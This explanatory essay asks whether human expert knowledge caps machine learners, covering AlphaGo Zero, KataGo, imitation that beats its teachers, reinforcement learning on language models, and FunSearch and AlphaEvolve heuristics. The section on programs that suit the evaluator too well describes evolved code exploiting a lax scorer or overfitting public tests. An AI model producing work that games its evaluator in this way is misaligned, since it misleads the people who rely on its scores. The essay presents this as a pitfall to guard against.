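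AlphaGo Zero's developers came close to making this ceiling argument in 2017. Silver and colleagues wrote that expert data "may impose a ceiling" on systems trained with it. In their announcement of the program, *AlphaGo Zero* (2017), Silver and Hassabis attributed its strength to being "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge".

### The bitter lesson

The best-known case for leaving human knowledge out of learning systems is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), by the reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton. He sees the same pattern throughout 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their knowledge of a task into a program, which helps at first, but progress then levels off. The breakthrough eventually comes from search and learning, which keep improving as computers get cheaper.

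In chess, deep search beat Kasparov while most computer-chess researchers were working on methods that used human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go 20 years later. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs with built-in knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed methods for finding edges and shapes.

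Sutton argues that knowledge and computation tend to conflict in practice, though he concedes that they "need not run counter to each other". Time spent on one is unavailable for the other, and built-in knowledge can complicate a program in ways that make it harder to scale up. This is advice about what to work on, not a claim that knowledge sets a logical limit, so it is weaker than the ceiling argument, and a team with time for both could avoid the problem. The history is also more mixed than the essay suggests, since grandmasters had helped to design Deep Blue's evaluation features.

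The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days in *A Better Lesson*. Brooks pointed out that the networks that had come to dominate computer vision still contained a lot of human design. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across a whole picture, so it doesn't have to learn separately what a cat looks like in each corner. People built this in because they knew that objects can appear anywhere. Brooks said that making a network discover this would greatly increase the computation needed for training. Brooks also noted that computing power was no longer getting cheaper as fast as it used to.

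Sutton accepts convolution, so part of the disagreement is about which knowledge researchers should build in. His essay lists symmetries among the things they should leave out, yet AlphaGo Zero had one built in. Because rotating or reflecting a Go board changes nothing important, its developers turned each position into eight training examples. They also supplied the rules, a scoring method and a network shaped like the board. These are facts about the game rather than opinions about how to play it, and it is hard to see how they could limit a player.

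### AlphaGo Zero against AlphaGo Master

The most direct evidence that human knowledge holds a learner back is AlphaGo Zero's match against AlphaGo Master, which AlphaGo Zero won by 89 games to 11. Master used the same kind of network, learning algorithm and search, but it began training by imitating human games. In a separate tournament with five seconds per move, AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 and Master had 4,858. That 327-point gap predicts a score of about 87 out of 100, close to the match result.

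Master differed from AlphaGo Zero in more than its use of human games. It also used hand-made features and rollouts, which are fast simulated games that help estimate who will win from a position. The version of AlphaGo Zero in this match trained for 40 days and had a network twice as deep as the version that trained for three days. Silver and colleagues do not give Master's size or training time. If Master was smaller or trained for less time, that could account for some of the 327 points.

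Network design can greatly affect playing strength. When the developers trained different designs on the same set of games, replacing the older type of layers added over 600 Elo points, and combining the policy and value networks added about 600 more. These changes probably explain much of AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win over AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol, because AlphaGo Lee had neither. They don't explain AlphaGo Zero's win over Master, which already had both.

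The network trained only to imitate human moves, which AlphaGo Zero overtook within a day, is a cleaner comparison because the two networks had the same design. But the imitating network was never trained further by self-play, so the comparison doesn't show whether a human start limits later learning. Testing that would require training copies of one network by self-play for the same long period, with half starting from human games and half from random play.

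Even taken at face value, the match doesn't support the full ceiling argument. Starting from human knowledge may have left Master weaker than AlphaGo Zero, but Master still surpassed human players, beating top professionals 60–0 in online games.

### How an imitator can beat its teachers

A system trained to match experts might still surpass them, because experts disagree and a system can match a group of them in more than one way.

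Suppose three experts face the same three positions, and every position has one good move. Expert A gets the first position wrong, B the second and C the third, so each expert is right two times out of three. A network that imitates them all learns to give the good move a probability of 2/3 in every position. If it picks moves with those probabilities, it does as well as the experts. If it always picks the most probable move, it is right every time, because two of the three experts choose the good move in every position.

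Real errors overlap more than this. If three experts each have a 0.7 chance of picking the better of two moves, independently of one another, the majority is right with probability

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784.

If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70% of the time and the vote gains nothing.

A setting called temperature lets a program move between copying the experts' probabilities and always choosing the most likely move. In the usual version, the program raises each probability to the power 1/*τ*, where *τ* is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If three moves have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. A temperature of 0.5 increases the first to 0.66, and a temperature of 0.1 increases it to 0.99.

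Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Transcendence* that a perfect imitator of several experts can't beat the best one when it samples at a temperature of 1, giving each answer as often as the experts do. This assumes that every expert is equally likely to have supplied the answer in any situation, so the imitator's expected score is the average of the experts' scores, which can't exceed the highest. At a low enough temperature, the imitator almost always gives the experts' most common answer, and it beats every expert if always giving that answer would.

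### Learning from weak chess players

To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained three networks to predict the next character in records of games from Lichess, an online chess site. One network's training data contained only games between players rated up to 1000, another's up to 1300 and the third's up to 1500. The researchers gave the networks neither the rules nor a picture of the board. Each network then played 300 games against Stockfish at three weak settings, and lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

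With the temperature near zero, the first two networks reached a rating of around 1500, well above anyone in their training data, but the third did not surpass the players in its data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player is rather like a 1500-rated player who blunders at random, so a vote removes the blunders, but that a 1500-rated player is less like a 2000-rated player who blunders at random. In support, they found that players' choices varied less in the datasets with higher rating limits, though they could measure this only in common positions, many of them from openings.

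Lowering the temperature raised the first network's estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per position. The gain was small in most positions and much larger in a few. The performance difference lemma, which inspired this test, allows for this pattern.

The comparison with people is somewhat indirect, because the team rated Stockfish's weak settings by playing them against bots. Zhang and colleagues also caution that removing errors does not "offer any evidence for a model being able to produce novel solutions" beyond human experts.

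### Lawyers, cryptographers and shared mistakes

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, describe two more ways for an imitator to beat its sources. One works when people mostly write about what they know. Say a lawyer is right about 90% of legal questions and 10% of cryptography questions, and the reverse is true of a cryptographer. On an equal mix of questions, each is right half the time. If each writes 80% of the text on their own subject, an exact imitator is right 74% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), even without lowering the temperature.

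The other way is to combine facts. One person may know the town where a painter was born, and another may know which country that town is in. A model that has learned both facts could name the painter's country of birth, although neither person can.

To test the effect of voting, Abreu and colleagues used invented facts that their small language model could not have seen before. Each simulated expert held true beliefs about 20% of the facts and false beliefs about the rest. After training on text from 100 such experts, the model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly. About 20 experts gave the right answer to each question, while the other 80 gave many different wrong answers. The false beliefs were random, which is the most favourable case possible, whereas real experts pick up misconceptions from one another.

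Imitation cannot correct mistakes that the experts share. A network trained to imitate backgammon experts from before TD-Gammon would have copied their habit of slotting with certain opening rolls. Neither changing the sampling temperature nor adding more games from the same experts would have fixed this.

### Who decides what counts as better

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, make a similar argument about rewards. Developers often train language models on people's ratings of the models' answers. The raters judge each answer without seeing what happens when somebody acts on it. Silver and Sutton argue that this usually creates "an impenetrable ceiling" on performance, because a model can't discover a strategy that the raters fail to appreciate.

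They would rather base rewards on measured consequences, such as exam results for a tutoring program. People can supply these rewards too. Someone who eats a cake and says it was delicious has measured the recipe's result, whereas an expert who only reads the recipe has predicted it.

This argument is more plausible than the original ceiling argument because it concerns the standard a system is trained to meet, which the system can't simply outgrow. But "impenetrable" is probably too strong. People can often recognise a better answer than they could have found, as with a crossword clue, so a system trained on ratings can improve beyond the raters' own work, up to the point where they can no longer tell good answers from better ones. Measured rewards also go wrong, as with the boat that circled for points, and Silver and Sutton suggest correcting these rewards with user feedback.

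Silver and Sutton object to relying on imitation alone, and their own leading example used human knowledge. AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people. It then generated another 100 million by practising with software that checks proofs.

### How a human start could become a trap

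A learner that starts from human games may keep expert habits that lose games, even if training rewards only winning, because it may never try the alternatives. If experts almost never play a certain move, a network trained on their games will give that move a low probability. A search like AlphaZero's, which is guided by the network's probabilities, will then rarely explore the move, so training will produce no evidence for raising its probability.

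The same thing can happen without human games. Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, a paper on KataGo, notes that a good move may look bad at first, so that the search drops it before discovering its value. Like AlphaZero, KataGo adds random noise in training, which makes up a quarter of each move's probability at the start of a search. It also gives every move it has tried at least

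√(2*PN*)

simulations, where *P* is the move's probability after adding noise and *N* is the total number of simulations so far. For a move with a probability of 0.01 in a search of 600 simulations, this comes to about 3.5. The program then removes most of the extra tries from the training targets, so the network doesn't learn to play bad moves just because the search had to examine them.

Such methods give a learner a better chance of overcoming its early biases, wherever they came from, but they are less likely to change how it plays when there are several good ways to play. Different runs of AlphaZero settled on different replies to the Ruy Lopez, and starting from human knowledge would probably have steered them towards whichever reply was popular at the time. In Hanabi or Diplomacy, where conventions matter, that influence could help a program that has to play with people.

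### Expert knowledge in KataGo

KataGo starts from random play and uses no human games, but Wu gave its network information that Go experts care about. Its inputs mark groups of stones that are close to capture, groups that are permanently safe, and stones that a player can catch in a ladder. In training, the network predicts the final score and the owner of each point on the board, as well as the winner.

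These extra predictions help because it is hard to tell from a win or a loss what caused it. If KataGo loses a game by misjudging one corner, the result gives it only one piece of feedback for the whole board. The ownership prediction gives it feedback on all 361 points, with the large errors concentrated in that corner.

Wu measured the value of each component by leaving it out of a training run of about two days:

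| Component left out | Specific to Go? | Training needed for the same strength |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership and score predictions | Yes | 1.65 times as much |
| Expert inputs and endgame shortcuts | Yes | 1.55 times |
| Layers that summarise the whole board | No | 1.60 times |
| Varying the amount of search between moves | No | 1.37 times |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | No | 1.30 times |
| Forced tries and their removal from the targets | No | 1.25 times |

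The gains from KataGo's two Go-specific components multiply to make training about 2.6 times as efficient, and those from its four general components multiply to about 3.6 times. In its main run, KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo with roughly a fiftieth of the computation. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) cautions that the usefulness of the general methods depends on the game.

The effect of expert knowledge on KataGo's final level is less clear. The ladder input provides information that self-taught networks struggle to learn. Wang and colleagues report that KataGo's improvements protect it from some known weaknesses of earlier Go programs, but not from the attack they developed themselves. By then KataGo was the strongest public Go program. Its networks had trained for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one graphics processor, about 30 times as long as in Wu's main run.

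So there is no sign that the expert inputs held KataGo back. A network can learn to ignore an input, and knowing that a ladder works doesn't force a player to start one. But without an equally long training run that leaves out the expert knowledge, nobody can say whether that knowledge raised the final level of play, slightly lowered it or made no difference. Wu mentions that the extra predictions could do harm by taking up some of the network's capacity, in which case it might help to give them less weight late in training.

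### Using an expert's advice as a floor

Some expert advice pulls a learner away from the best solution. *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (Lee, Hong and Agrawal, 2025) gives the example of training a humanoid robot to walk as fast as possible. A reward for walking like a person gives the robot more frequent feedback, but may prevent it from finding a faster gait that no person uses.

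Their method, HEPO, trains two policies side by side. One maximises only the hand-written reward, *H*. The other maximises the sum of *H* and the real task reward, *J*, on the condition that

*J*(second policy) ≥ *J*(first policy).

To enforce this, HEPO multiplies the task reward by 1 + *α*. The value of *α* rises when the second policy is doing worse at the task than the first, and falls when the second is doing better. The two rewards count equally when *α* is 0, and the task reward counts five times as much as the other when *α* is 4.

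Across 29 simulated robot tasks, HEPO had a 62% chance of beating a policy trained on the expert reward alone. Training on the task reward alone usually did worse than either, so the expert rewards helped despite their flaws. In another test, 12 graduate students had a short time to write rewards for a robot arm that opens a cabinet. Two made a sign error that rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet. HEPO clearly beat ordinary training with nine of the 12 rewards.

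The floor is less solid than the condition suggests, since a 62% chance of doing better leaves a good chance of doing no better. It is also set by a policy trained on an expert's reward, which may be much worse at the task than the expert. And having a floor doesn't remove the ceiling. Suppose the robot could adopt one of these gaits:

| Gait | Speed (*J*) | Bonus for walking like a person (*H*) | Sum |
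|---|---|---|---|
| Most human-like | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Slightly unusual | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Very unusual | 7 | 0 | 7 |

A policy trained on *H* alone would choose the first gait, so the minimum speed is 3. All three gaits meet the condition, and HEPO would choose the second because it has the highest sum. The robot would move faster than it would with the expert reward alone, but it would still miss the fastest gait. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that HEPO is not guaranteed to find the best policy.

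### Does reinforcement learning add anything to a language model?

Language models first learn to predict human text, which, according to the ceiling argument, should limit them. Developers then often train the resulting base model with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths and coding exercises. In 2025 researchers disagreed about whether this second stage gives a model new abilities or only makes it better at using the ones it has.

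Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University argued that it mostly does the latter, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* Their measure was pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. For a single problem with a chance *p* of success on each attempt, this is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with many attempts. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time, and training raises its success rate to 90% on the first but lowers it to zero on the second. With one attempt per problem, the average score rises from 2% to 45%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only the first. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning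 had made the models more reliable at finding solutions they could already produce, but had narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

Xumeng Wen and colleagues objected that some of the base models' successes were lucky guesses. In one of the maths contests that both groups used, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. When Wen and colleagues counted an attempt only if its reasoning was also correct, the trained model kept its lead on such contests. Their objection is a good one for maths problems with short answers, but lucky guesses don't explain the similar pattern in coding, where a program that passes its tests is very hard to guess.

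In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia argued that the earlier models hadn't trained for long enough. They trained a small model for over 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks, and it learned to solve some problems that the starting model had failed on every attempt. This is fairly strong evidence that reinforcement learning can expand the range of problems a model can solve. But the starting model had already learned from a larger model's written reasoning, so it was not a plain base model.

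The dispute also depends on what counts as already having an ability. A base model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so with enough attempts it would produce any proof. If that counted as having the ability, AlphaZero would have learned nothing either, since its untrained network could have played a perfect game by luck.

Suppose a proof takes 100 steps, and a base model has a 0.5 chance of getting each one right. Its chance of completing the proof is 0.5¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰. If training raises the chance per step to 0.99, the model completes the proof 37% of the time. The base model could already do every step, but in practice only the trained model can prove the theorem. So even if Yue and colleagues are right that training mainly strengthens existing behavior, it could still take a model well beyond what its base version would achieve.

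### Open problems in mathematics

By late 2026, open problems in mathematics provided a much harder test than contest problems. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 LessWrong post, djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Thirty-two of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of results from AI. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in a single year was four.

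Nobody had solved these problems before, so an AI system that solved one could not have copied the answer from its training text, and a vote among experts would not have helped. These results refute the ceiling argument if it means that a system that starts from human text can only repeat what people have worked out.

djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. This is evidence against the weaker claim that AI only searches faster than people for a lucky example that disproves a conjecture.

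The count doesn't settle the dispute about reinforcement learning, because it shows only which problems were solved, not how each system was trained or how many attempts it made. Some of the proofs may combine techniques that different specialists already knew, much as a model can connect the painter's town to its country. Such proofs would still be discoveries, and mathematicians often make discoveries this way.

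Mathematics is also an unusually favourable field, because software can check a formal proof without relying on anyone's opinion of the approach. The results therefore fit Silver and Sutton's view that the source of the reward matters more than the starting point, but they are much weaker evidence about fields where people have to judge the answers. They also do not show that human text is harmless, because there is no equally capable mathematical system trained without it for comparison.

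### When prior knowledge sets the limit

Whether expert knowledge limits a learner depends mainly on whether training can overrule it.

| How the knowledge enters | Can training overrule it? | Likely effect on the final level |
|---|---|---|
| As a starting point, followed by practice with a measured result | Yes, if the learner explores enough | Little, unless there are several good ways to play |
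| As an extra input | Yes | None, or a gain where the network learns the fact badly |
| As an extra reward | Only in part | A cap if the extra reward conflicts with the task |
| As the only examples to copy | No | A cap at the experts' shared mistakes |
| As the final judge | No | A cap at what the judge can recognise |
| As a restriction on the possible solutions | No | A cap if the best solution lies outside it |

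The restrictions are easy to overlook because they don't look like advice. The learned optimisers, for example, had to handle each adjustable number separately, and more training could not change that. Researchers who search for heuristics written as code face the same choice when they decide how much of the program to write themselves.

Short experiments can't show whether expert knowledge limits a learner or only speeds up its early progress. Suppose that after two days a learner with expert knowledge is 150 Elo points ahead of one without it. If the lead shrinks to zero after two months, the knowledge only saved time. If the lead is still 150 points when both have stopped improving, the knowledge raised the learner's final level. If the learner without expert knowledge is ahead by then, the knowledge lowered the other's final level. By Sutton's account, the first two days would look much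 the same in all three cases.

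## Heuristics that machines write as readable code

A learned rule is easier to compare with an expert's when it is a short program. Researchers can see which quantities each rule uses, delete a line and run the program again. In AlphaZero, by contrast, researchers had to fit probes to thousands of activations to look for king safety, and they still couldn't say how the network used what they found.

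Real and colleagues evolved programs like this in 2020, but their search made random changes, and most random changes do nothing useful. Since 2023 researchers have mostly used language models to generate the changes. A model trained on a lot of code usually produces programs that run.

### How FunSearch works

The best-studied example is FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) describe in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. The user supplies an evaluator, which is a program that scores candidate solutions, and a skeleton with one function left to improve. For a packing problem, the skeleton takes each item in turn, uses the function to score every bin with enough room, and puts the item in the bin with the highest score. FunSearch changes only the scoring function, in a loop:

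1. It picks two earlier versions of the function, favouring short ones with high scores, and puts them in a prompt with the better one second.
2. A language model writes the next version.
3. The evaluator runs this version on a set of practice problems. FunSearch discards it if it crashes, takes too long or gives invalid answers.
4. FunSearch stores the surviving version with its score, so that it can appear in later prompts.

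The published results took about a million suggestions from a model with no extra training on these problems. Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe the model as a source of programs "with occasionally interesting ideas", so the method relies heavily on the evaluator to discard the rest.

A search like this can get stuck on variations of one mediocre program. FunSearch therefore runs several separate populations, called islands. Every four hours it clears the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest, and restarts each from the best program on a surviving island.

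### Best fit and the rule that replaced it

In online bin packing, items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and each must go into a bin before the next item is known. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. The two most common human rules are first fit, which uses the first bin with enough room, and best fit, which uses the fullest bin with enough room. FunSearch started from best fit.

In one version of the problem, each bin holds 150 units and the items are whole numbers from 20 to 100, all equally likely. Herrmann and Pallez (2025) take apart the rule that FunSearch evolved for it in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*. Like best fit, it looks at only one quantity, the space that would be left in a bin after adding the item:

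| Space left in the bin | Best fit | FunSearch's score | Effect of FunSearch's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | First choice, tightest first | 4 | First choice |
| 3 | Next choice | 3 | Next choice |
| 4 to 5 | Next choice | 2 | Next choice |
| 6 to 7 | Next choice | 1 | Next choice |
| 8 to 21 | Next choice | 0.9 to 0.98 | Never chosen |
| 22 or more | Last choice, tightest first | 0.99 | Takes the first such bin, which may be a new one |

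An empty bin is always available and always scores 0.99, so the rule never picks a bin with a lower score. The two rules therefore treat tight fits the same way but middling fits differently.

Suppose three open bins have 60, 75 and 90 units free, and an item of size 50 arrives. Best fit puts it in the first bin, leaving 10 units that no later item can use, because every item is at least 20. FunSearch's rule puts it in the second bin, leaving 25. If the next item has size 58, FunSearch's rule can put it in the first bin and waste only 2 units. Best fit has to put it in the second bin, leaving 17. Both rules leave 117 units free in total, but 27 of them are unusable with best fit, compared with 2 with FunSearch's rule.

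Keeping a bin open helps only if a suitable item arrives later. Herrmann and Pallez found that best fit still does better when there are fewer than about 90 items.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues measured how many more bins each rule used than a lower bound on the number needed. On the smallest of four standard sets of problems, the excess was 5.81% for best fit and 5.30% for FunSearch's rule. On the largest, the figures were 4.94% and 2.47%. FunSearch developed its rule using only problems of the smallest size, so the rule carried over well to longer sequences of the same kind of item.

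The code looks more complicated than it is. The different scores for leaving 8 to 21 units have no effect because they are all below 0.99. Herrmann and Pallez replaced the list of conditions with a simpler rule, which uses best fit if it leaves less than 7 units and otherwise takes the first bin that would have more than 21 left. Across 1,000 problems, the simpler rule used the same number of bins as the original 68.8% of the time and differed by one bin in the rest.

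### When readable code is hard to understand

FunSearch's other packing rule is much harder to follow. It is for bins of size 100 and items from a Weibull distribution, a hump-shaped distribution that here gives sizes clustered around 40 and few small items. The rule begins by calculating

*f* = (*b* − *c*)²/*s* + *b*²/*s*² + *b*²/*s*³,

where *s* is the size of the item, *b* is the space free in the bin and *c* is the most space free in any bin. It changes the sign of *f* unless the item would fill the bin exactly. Then it subtracts from each bin's score the score of the bin before it in the list. There is no obvious reason why a bin's neighbour in a list should matter, but the rule works extremely well. With 100,000 items, its excess was 0.03%, against 3.79% for best fit.

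Herrmann and Pallez could not explain the rule by reading its four or so lines of code, so they ran it and compared its choices, item by item, with those of worst fit, a human rule that uses the emptiest bin. They concluded that it usually takes an exact fit if there is one, otherwise takes the emptiest bin if that would leave more than about 20 units free, and otherwise opens a new bin. The number 20 does not appear in the code. They had studied the program from the outside, much as they would have studied a neural network, and they argue that it is readable without being interpretable.

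Both evolved rules depend on the same idea, which needs only two numbers, *a* and *b*. The rule uses best fit if that leaves at most *a* units of space in the bin. Otherwise it picks a bin that would have at least *b* units left, or opens a new bin if there isn't one. Tuning *a* and *b* to each distribution took minutes on a laptop, and the resulting rules used 0.71% fewer bins than FunSearch's rule for the uniform items and 0.12% fewer than its rule for the Weibull items.

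People could beat FunSearch's rules even on the problems used to develop those rules. But they did so after studying the rules, and Herrmann and Pallez accept that knowing that something better than best fit existed may have helped. They see this as informed exploration rather than insight from the model, though a machine that helps experts decide where to look is still useful.

Reading the code was more directly useful in mathematics. A cap set is a collection of points, on a grid with three positions in each dimension, that contains no three points in a line. Mathematicians want to know how fast the largest cap sets grow as dimensions are added. FunSearch first raised the lower limit on a measure of this growth from 2.2180 to 2.2184. Romera-Paredes and colleagues then read the program responsible and noticed that it treated four groups of three coordinates in the same way. They narrowed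 the search to objects with this symmetry, and FunSearch raised the limit to 2.2202. The known upper limit is 2.756, so the question is far from settled.

### Do the packing rules work elsewhere?

Best fit works on many kinds of packing problem, but each evolved rule was trained on one kind. In *Beyond the Hype*, Sim, Renau and Hart (2025) compared five evolved rules with five human ones on 6,064 problems from 12 collections. They left out two collections that matched the evolved rules' training problems.

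Best fit came first overall, FunSearch's rule for uniform items came second, and its Weibull rule came last. On average, the Weibull rule used about 113% more bins than the lower bound, compared with 5.85% more for best fit. Sim and colleagues also retuned the numbers in the evolved rules, but this changed the rules' overall results by 2.5% at most, so the problem was in their structure.

An evolved rule won on two of the collections, one of which also used Weibull items. A company that always packs the same mix of parcels could reasonably prefer a specialised rule, as long as it notices when the mix changes. These rules beat best fit on average for one stated kind of problem, but most of them fail on new kinds.

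Best fit may also have been too weak a baseline. It uses no information about which sizes are likely, while FunSearch could adapt its rule to the distribution. Herrmann and Pallez found no earlier research on these particular distributions, so no expert had tried to write a special rule for them. FunSearch had beaten the experts' general-purpose rule, and when two experts later wrote special rules, these did slightly better than FunSearch's. Romera-Paredes and colleagues mention earlier evolved rules that beat best fit by remembering previous items, but their main results compare FunSearch only with first fit and best fit.

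Later work kept this choice of baseline. *Evolution of Heuristics* (2024) describes EoH, which evolves a description in words alongside each program. Its packing experiments used five Weibull problems for training and compared the resulting heuristic with first fit, best fit and FunSearch. *GigaEvo* (2025) reports an excess of 0.55% on Weibull items, down from FunSearch's 0.68%. This is an improvement on this test, but the test is weak evidence about packing in general.

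### AlphaEvolve's results

AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor at DeepMind, can rewrite whole programs instead of a single function. It uses a fast language model to produce many ideas and a stronger one to produce better ideas. In the announcement, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the team reports trying it on over 50 open problems in mathematics:

| Result | Share of problems | Number if there were exactly 50 |
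|---|---|---|
| Matched the best known solution | about 75% | 37 or 38 |
| Improved on the best known solution | about 20% | 10 |
| Neither | about 5% | 2 or 3 |

Only the 20% is evidence of surpassing people. One of these results is a record-breaking arrangement of 593 spheres in 11 dimensions that all touch a central sphere of the same size. Separately, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best earlier method, from 1969.

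The 75% is harder to interpret. Some of the known solutions may already be the best possible. In other cases, the search may have stopped where people did, or the answer may have been in the language model's training data. Two solutions with the same score may also be different.

Most of these programs build a mathematical object once, whereas a heuristic is used repeatedly to make decisions in new situations. AlphaEvolve's best-known heuristic works in Google's data centres, where software called Borg assigns computing jobs to machines. According to VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code*, the rule deals with stranded resources, such as idle processors on a machine whose memory is full. Google DeepMind reported that the rule recovered 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average and had been in use for over a year.

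The gain is a small percentage, but it amounts to a very large number of machines. Google also says it values being able to read and debug the rule, a practical advantage over a neural network. The gain is relative to whatever rule Google used before, on Google's own jobs, so outsiders can't check how hard that rule was to beat.

### Systems research, planning and programming contests

*Barbarians at the Gate* (2025), by Audrey Cheng, Shu Liu and colleagues at Berkeley, applies the same kind of loop to problems from computer systems research. One case involves language models that divide their work among many specialised parts, called experts. A balancing program must quickly spread the busiest experts across the available chips. DeepSeek's open-source program took about 540 milliseconds, an unpublished one from an AI lab took 19.6, and the evolved program took 3.7 with a similar balance.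 The evolved program is therefore nearly 150 times as fast as DeepSeek's and about five times as fast as the lab's, so a comparison with the public program alone would greatly overestimate what the search added.

The other results were more modest. For jobs on cheap cloud machines that the provider can take back at any time, the evolved policy saved an average of 7% more than the best published one. For copying data between cloud regions, the evolved method only matched the published one.

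Classical planning means finding a series of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal, such as delivering every package. Planning programs use heuristics to estimate how far a situation is from the goal. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2025), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp asked language models to write several heuristics in Python for each type of problem, then tested them on practice problems and kept the best, without asking the model to improve it. The same planner solved more new problems with these heuristics than with the standard ones. As in bin packing, the standard heuristics work on any type of problem while the new ones are specialised, which accounts for part of the gain.

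Programming contests avoid several of these difficulties. AtCoder, a Japanese site, holds contests in which people write heuristics for optimisation problems that are too hard to solve exactly. The problems are new, everyone has the same time, and the opponents are some of the best in the world. OpenAI's system came second in the ten-hour heuristic final of July 2025, behind the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, who scored about 9.5% more. That December, an agent from Sakana AI won one of AtCoder's shorter heuristic contests.

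### Programs that suit the evaluator too well

Evolutionary search selects programs by the score an evaluator gives them, and *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes that the user typically supplies the evaluator. If an evaluator for bin packing counts the bins but doesn't check that every item is in one, a program that leaves out the large items would get an excellent score. Readable code helps because a person who reads it may notice the omission.

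Writing a good evaluator can be slow. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using AlphaEvolve, reports that the experts spent many months discovering unstated constraints they had to give the system before it would produce valid solutions.

A milder version of the problem is overfitting, where a program fits the practice problems too closely. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues measured this in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026), using AtCoder problems, which have both public and hidden tests. They took the programs that four evolutionary systems had found using the public tests and scored them on the hidden ones. Two of the systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve improved its public score but lost 1,610 rating points on the hidden tests, while another system, OpenEvolve, gained 1,606.

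Pelleriti and colleagues also examined records of 121 runs to see what the systems had changed. The most common edit was adjusting a number. Changes to a program's overall design were rarer, but each was more likely to help. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines added were identical to lines deleted earlier.

Researchers tested how much the search adds beyond tuning by taking programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems and tuning the numbers in them with a standard method, limited to 24 tries. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program did at least as well as the best program from the whole run. In one case, the run had reached a score of 0.521, and tuning an earlier program gave 0.886. Comparisons between an evolved rule and an expert's should therefore tune the numbers in the expert's rule too, since the evolved rule may do better only because its numbers are better.

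They also reran the prompts behind 36 improvements, ten times each. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but the new programs typically reached about 76% of the original score. Much of the detail in an evolved program is therefore accidental, like AlphaZero's choice of reply to the Ruy Lopez. A researcher who compares one evolved rule with a human rule line by line may be explaining differences that another run would not have produced.

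### How much should people build in?

FunSearch's islands, prompts and skeletons are all human designs, and later systems added more. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SimpleEvol*, ask whether this structure stops researchers from getting the full benefit of better language models. They measure how much of it a system has with an index,

*M* + *K* + log₁₀(1 + *Q*),

where *M* is the number of components that manage the search, *K* is the number of different kinds of request to the model, and *Q* is the average number of requests in a run. EoH has two such components and four kinds of request, and makes 828 requests, so its index is 2 + 4 + 2.919, or about 8.9.

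The researchers then ran each system with ten language models and plotted the quality of its heuristics against the models' scores on general tests. The slope of each system's line shows how much the system gains from a better model. The tasks included finding a short tour of a set of cities and planning routes for trucks with limited capacity.

| System | *M* | *K* | Index | Slope, city tours | Slope, truck routes |
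|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleEvol | 1 | 2 | 6.0 | 2.19 | 6.21 |
| FunSearch | 3 | 1 | 6.9 | 1.82 | 5.44 |
| EoH | 2 | 4 | 8.9 | 1.51 | 3.66 |
| ReEvo | 2 | 4 | 9.1 | 0.82 | 2.08 |

SimpleEvol, the paper's own system, develops a single line of heuristics. The model writes a heuristic, receives the results and writes another. Every few rounds, it also receives a summary of past attempts. SimpleEvol has the lowest index and the steepest slopes, which fits Sutton's bitter lesson.

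The pattern rests on only four systems and a debatable index. Without *K*, FunSearch would count as the most hand-designed of the four, and it has the second-steepest slope. The index also ignores components that only store information, which can matter a lot. When Zhu and colleagues stopped giving the model its best heuristic so far, SimpleEvol's 50-city tours went from 10.0% to 14.6% longer than the reference tours. A little well-chosen structure seems to help, at least with the weak model they used for this test.

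The reference tours came from LKH-3, a solver written by a human expert. With one of the strongest models tested, SimpleEvol's heuristic for 100 cities produced tours 6.5% longer than LKH-3's, and FunSearch's produced tours 7.3% longer. A system can therefore beat every other machine-written rule in a table and still be well behind the best human software, although LKH-3 also uses far more computation on each tour than a rule that just picks the next city.

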